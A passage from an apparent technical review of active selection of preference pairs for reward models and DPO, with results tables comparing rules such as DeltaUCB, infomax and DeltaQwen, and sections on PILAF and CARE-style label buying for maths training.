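| DeltaUCB | 2.6 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | 3.3 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Random | 1.0 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | not given | +0.037 | +0.295 |
| Best of four with one of the others | 0.9 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.3 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
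| Infomax | 0.5 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |

DeltaQwen always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. It needs no annotator because it assumes that the larger model's answer is better. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. MaxMinLCB looks for a response that does well against every other response, and pairs it with the one it does worst against.

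By our calculation, the rank correlation between the two gains is 0.21 across the ten rows and 0.67 without DeltaQwen. The team repeated the experiment with three other prompt collections, where the correlation is 0.1 to 0.4 with DeltaQwen and 0.5 to 0.9 without it. Nine or ten rows are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the pattern suggests that rules that do better on one goal usually do better on the other, and that DeltaQwen, an unusual rule, accounts for most of the conflict between the goals.

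DeltaQwen's reward model was trained on answers from only two language models, so it could do well during training by learning to recognise which model wrote each answer. This helps little on a benchmark with answers from many models. Melikidze and colleagues similarly blame the lack of variety in DeltaQwen's data.

Infomax is the other exception. Its reward model gain was 0.019 higher than random selection's, just under the 0.02 that the team treats as significant, and over the four prompt collections the two rules' gains were almost equal. Infomax's policies, however, were clearly worse. The data therefore show that two datasets can be about equally good for a reward model while one is much worse for DPO. They don't show that seeking uncertainty improves the reward model but harms the policy.

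This is partly because infomax disproportionately selected responses from small, older models, whose quality is erratic and therefore hard to predict. Even the preferred responses averaged only 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.5 under random selection.

### Why a large gap might help

The gap-seeking rules draw on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than its own.

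In a simple demonstration, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially put an average of 5.9 bold headings in its answers. After training to imitate answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO training to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it averaged 81, turning almost every word into a heading. DPO had trained it to add more headings rather than to aim for three. The same could happen with any unwanted feature that consistently separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones.

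Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Two "teachers" label each example, and a "student" learns to favour the better teacher's label over the worse one's. Let α be the cosine of the angle between a classifier's weights and the correct weights. The student improves if

(α_better − α_worse) · (1 − α_student²) > α_student · (overlap between the student's errors and the difference in the teachers' errors)

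With many dimensions, the overlap is usually close to zero, so almost any gap between the teachers is enough. For example, teachers with α of 0.3 and 0.1 classify 60% and 53% of examples correctly, yet together they can improve a student that gets 70% right. The left-hand side grows in proportion to the gap, so a wider gap allows more overlap between their errors.

A large reward gap should also make labels less noisy, which is the explanation Melikidze and colleagues offer for their results. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the better response 57% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.3, the estimated gap between C and D, and 90% of the time when they differ by 2.2, the gap between A and D.

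Some evidence suggests that the direction in which labels push the policy matters more than the accuracy of each label. When Geng and colleagues trained a policy to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. GPT-4o's labels differed for about a fifth of the pairs, but using its labels for all the pairs did not improve the result (62.9). Many of the disputed pairs were probably close in quality, though, so their labels may have mattered little.

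Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets by pairing answers from seven Qwen models of different sizes. Policies improved as the average quality gap between chosen and rejected answers rose to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, but wider gaps brought no further improvement. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the policy worse, possibly because DPO then lowered the probability of rejected answers that were better than the policy's own.

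Random pairs in the later experiment had an average gap of 1.0, well past that plateau, yet policies improved much more with gaps above 2.5. The two scales differ because the teams used different judges. Geng and colleagues also included pairs in which the smaller model wrote the better answer, which reduces the average gap. But the size of the gap can't be the whole explanation, since DeltaQwen has a better policy than MaxMin despite a much smaller gap.

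### The conflict with information theory

When two responses differ greatly in reward, a label comparing them provides little information because its outcome is predictable. Very small differences are no better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that one uncertainty criterion selects the questions whose answers are expected to be most random.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, since in the one-feature case of optimal design, about 92% of people prefer the same response in the most informative pair. This may be why DeltaUCB's pairs were also good for training reward models.

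Oh and colleagues got poor results when they selected pairs with large reward gaps, but they measured the gap with the policy's own implicit reward, so their rule may have picked mostly pairs that the policy already ranked correctly. Melikidze and colleagues measured the gap with a separate reward model and began DPO only after collecting the data, so every pair started with the same weight in training.

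Gap-seeking can move a policy away from bad responses, but it is an inefficient way to choose between good ones, as an example from Li and Yan illustrates. One response has a reward of 0 and two good ones have rewards of 10 and 8 (their example does not specify the highest reward). The poor response beats the better of the two about once in 22,000 comparisons and the other about once in 3,000, so comparing each good response with the poor one would take thousands of labels to show which is better. When people compare the two good responses directly, 88% prefer the better one.

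### How far the result extends

The published gains for the new rules are probably too high. When the team repeated the selection with five random seeds, DeltaUCB's average policy gain fell from 0.120 to 0.101, and its reward model gain fell from 0.339 to 0.282. DRTS's gains in the repeated runs were 0.114 and 0.277, respectively. The policy gains are still more than twice that of random selection, but the advantage in reward modelling disappears.

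Tuning may account for part of the difference. The team tried 12 settings for each active rule and kept the best, judged on the same benchmarks reported in the results. Picking the best of 12 equally good but noisy runs would typically add about 0.018 to DeltaUCB's reward model gain, a third of the shortfall. The team also chose different DeltaUCB settings for the two tests, so its two gains appear to come from different datasets. Infomax used the same settings for both, so the contrast between its two gains is more trustworthy.

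Much of the policy gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model. Without it, DeltaUCB's lead over random selection falls from 0.074 to 0.031, and nearly all of the remaining lead comes from the truthfulness benchmark. Random pairs did slightly better on instruction following.

The training algorithm matters even more. The team also trained policies with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO that also use preference pairs.

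| Selection rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |

With SimPO, the differences between random selection and the gap-seeking rules were about as large as the variation between training seeds. SimPO trained on random pairs also beat DPO trained on DeltaUCB's pairs, so changing the algorithm helped more than changing the queries. The gap-seeking rules still needed far fewer labelled pairs than random selection to reach these scores. Infomax did badly with all three algorithms, and under IPO its policy lost almost all ability to solve maths word problems.

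DRTS also needs candidate responses with a large gap between them. Its policy gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017 when it could choose only among responses from the 15 largest models, but was 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest models. In online RLHF, the candidates usually all come from the current policy and are much more alike, so there may be few pairs with a large gap for the same rule to select.

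The experiment's biggest limitation on the question of accuracy is that no policy was trained on these reward models. It compares two uses of preference data, so it doesn't show how a reward model's accuracy affects reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues' results suggest one way that gaps could matter there. Clearly separated pairs might teach a reward model to spread its scores more widely, which could speed up learning, but the experiment didn't measure reward variance.

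The PPO experiments of Malik and colleagues give a rough idea of what might happen, since they used the same benchmark and starting policy. Their reward models that scored between about 50% and 69% produced similar policies if Tulu's comparisons were in the training data. Those that scored 42% or less produced worse ones. DeltaQwen's reward model scored 39%, and those from the other rules scored between 51% and 63%. If the same pattern held, DeltaQwen's data would be a poor choice for PPO despite producing the best DPO policy, and the other rules' policies would differ much less than under DPO.

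### Choosing queries by their effect on the policy

Reducing the reward model's uncertainty everywhere is one way to guarantee a good policy. If no estimated reward is wrong by more than ε, a policy that gives the response with the highest estimated reward loses at most 2ε in true reward compared with the best response. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) selects the prompt and pair of responses with the greatest uncertainty, so that uncertainty falls quickly across all prompts.

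This approach can waste labels on responses already known to be poor, such as C and D in the four-response example. Only comparing A and B could change which response looks best.

Yet double Thompson sampling, which compares the top candidates in this way, produced poor DPO policies. This is probably because DPO has to teach the policy to write better answers to new prompts, and two excellent answers to one prompt provide little contrast to learn from. Comparing the top candidates makes more sense for best-of-n, which picks an answer from a list, and Dwaracherla and colleagues found that it worked well there.

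*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) combines the two aims. Its method selects a response that is likely to be the best, then pairs it with another that either also scores highly or has the most uncertain chance of beating it.

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) starts from the policy's training objective instead. DPO learns from the error in a predicted preference, σ(true reward gap) − σ(implicit reward gap), whereas the gradient of the true objective depends on the error in the reward gap itself. The sigmoid is nearly flat for large gaps, so DPO responds too weakly to errors when the gaps are large.

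PILAF corrects this by changing which responses people compare. At least half the time, it draws one response from a version of the policy that exaggerates what training has reinforced so far, and the other from a version that partly reverses it. Otherwise it draws both from the current policy. We calculate from the formulas that, compared with ordinary sampling, this makes pairs with an implicit reward gap of 1 about 1.3 times as common relative to pairs with no gap, and pairs with a gap of 3 about 5.5 times as common. These factors exactly offset the flattening of the sigmoid, so the DPO gradient points in the direction that most improves the true objective, apart from a second-order error.

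In tests with Llama-3.1-8B and new labels after each pass over the data, a practical version of PILAF matched the performance of other sampling methods with over 40% less annotation and computation. A Skywork reward model both labelled the pairs and measured the final reward, so that model's flaws may have inflated the policy's score.

### Active labelling with checkable answers

When a task has a correct answer, a developer can calculate how much a label would change the policy's next update. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies maths training in which correct answers are expensive to obtain. If a problem has no labelled answer, the policy's most common answer is used as a provisional label. This works for a while, but rewarding wrong majority answers makes the policy repeat them more often, and training eventually collapses.

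They measure the value of a correct answer by the distance between the GRPO advantages calculated with it and those calculated with the provisional label. Suppose that five of eight responses agree on a wrong answer, two are right and one gives another wrong answer. The provisional label gives the two correct responses an advantage of −1.29 each, and the true label gives them +1.73. Over all eight responses, the distance is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7. If none of the eight responses is right, the distance is only 2.8, because the true label removes a harmful update but leaves nothing to reinforce. If the majority answer is right, the distance is zero.

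A developer can't calculate this distance before buying the label. The team's method, CARE, therefore trains two small classifiers to predict it from features such as the spread of answers and response length. CARE keeps the provisional labels that look reliable, buys correct answers where the predicted distance is largest, and discards the remaining problems.

The next table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks. The labels came from an existing answer key. Every row except the last used labels for 20% of the problems.

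| How the labelled problems were chosen | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Most varied answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| Largest true distance | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All problems labelled | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE came close to full labelling for the smallest and largest models. It beat even the rule that used the true distances but kept the provisional labels on all the other problems, so much of CARE's advantage must come from discarding doubtful labels rather than from better selection. The fairest test of selection compares the true-distance rule with random choice, since both treat the unlabelled problems in the same way. Selection gained 4.1 points for the largest model, 2.8 for the middle one and nothing for the smallest.

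This calculation is harder for preference comparisons because each label changes the reward model's weights, and therefore its scores on many prompts. The correct answer to a maths problem determines the reward of every response, but only for that problem.
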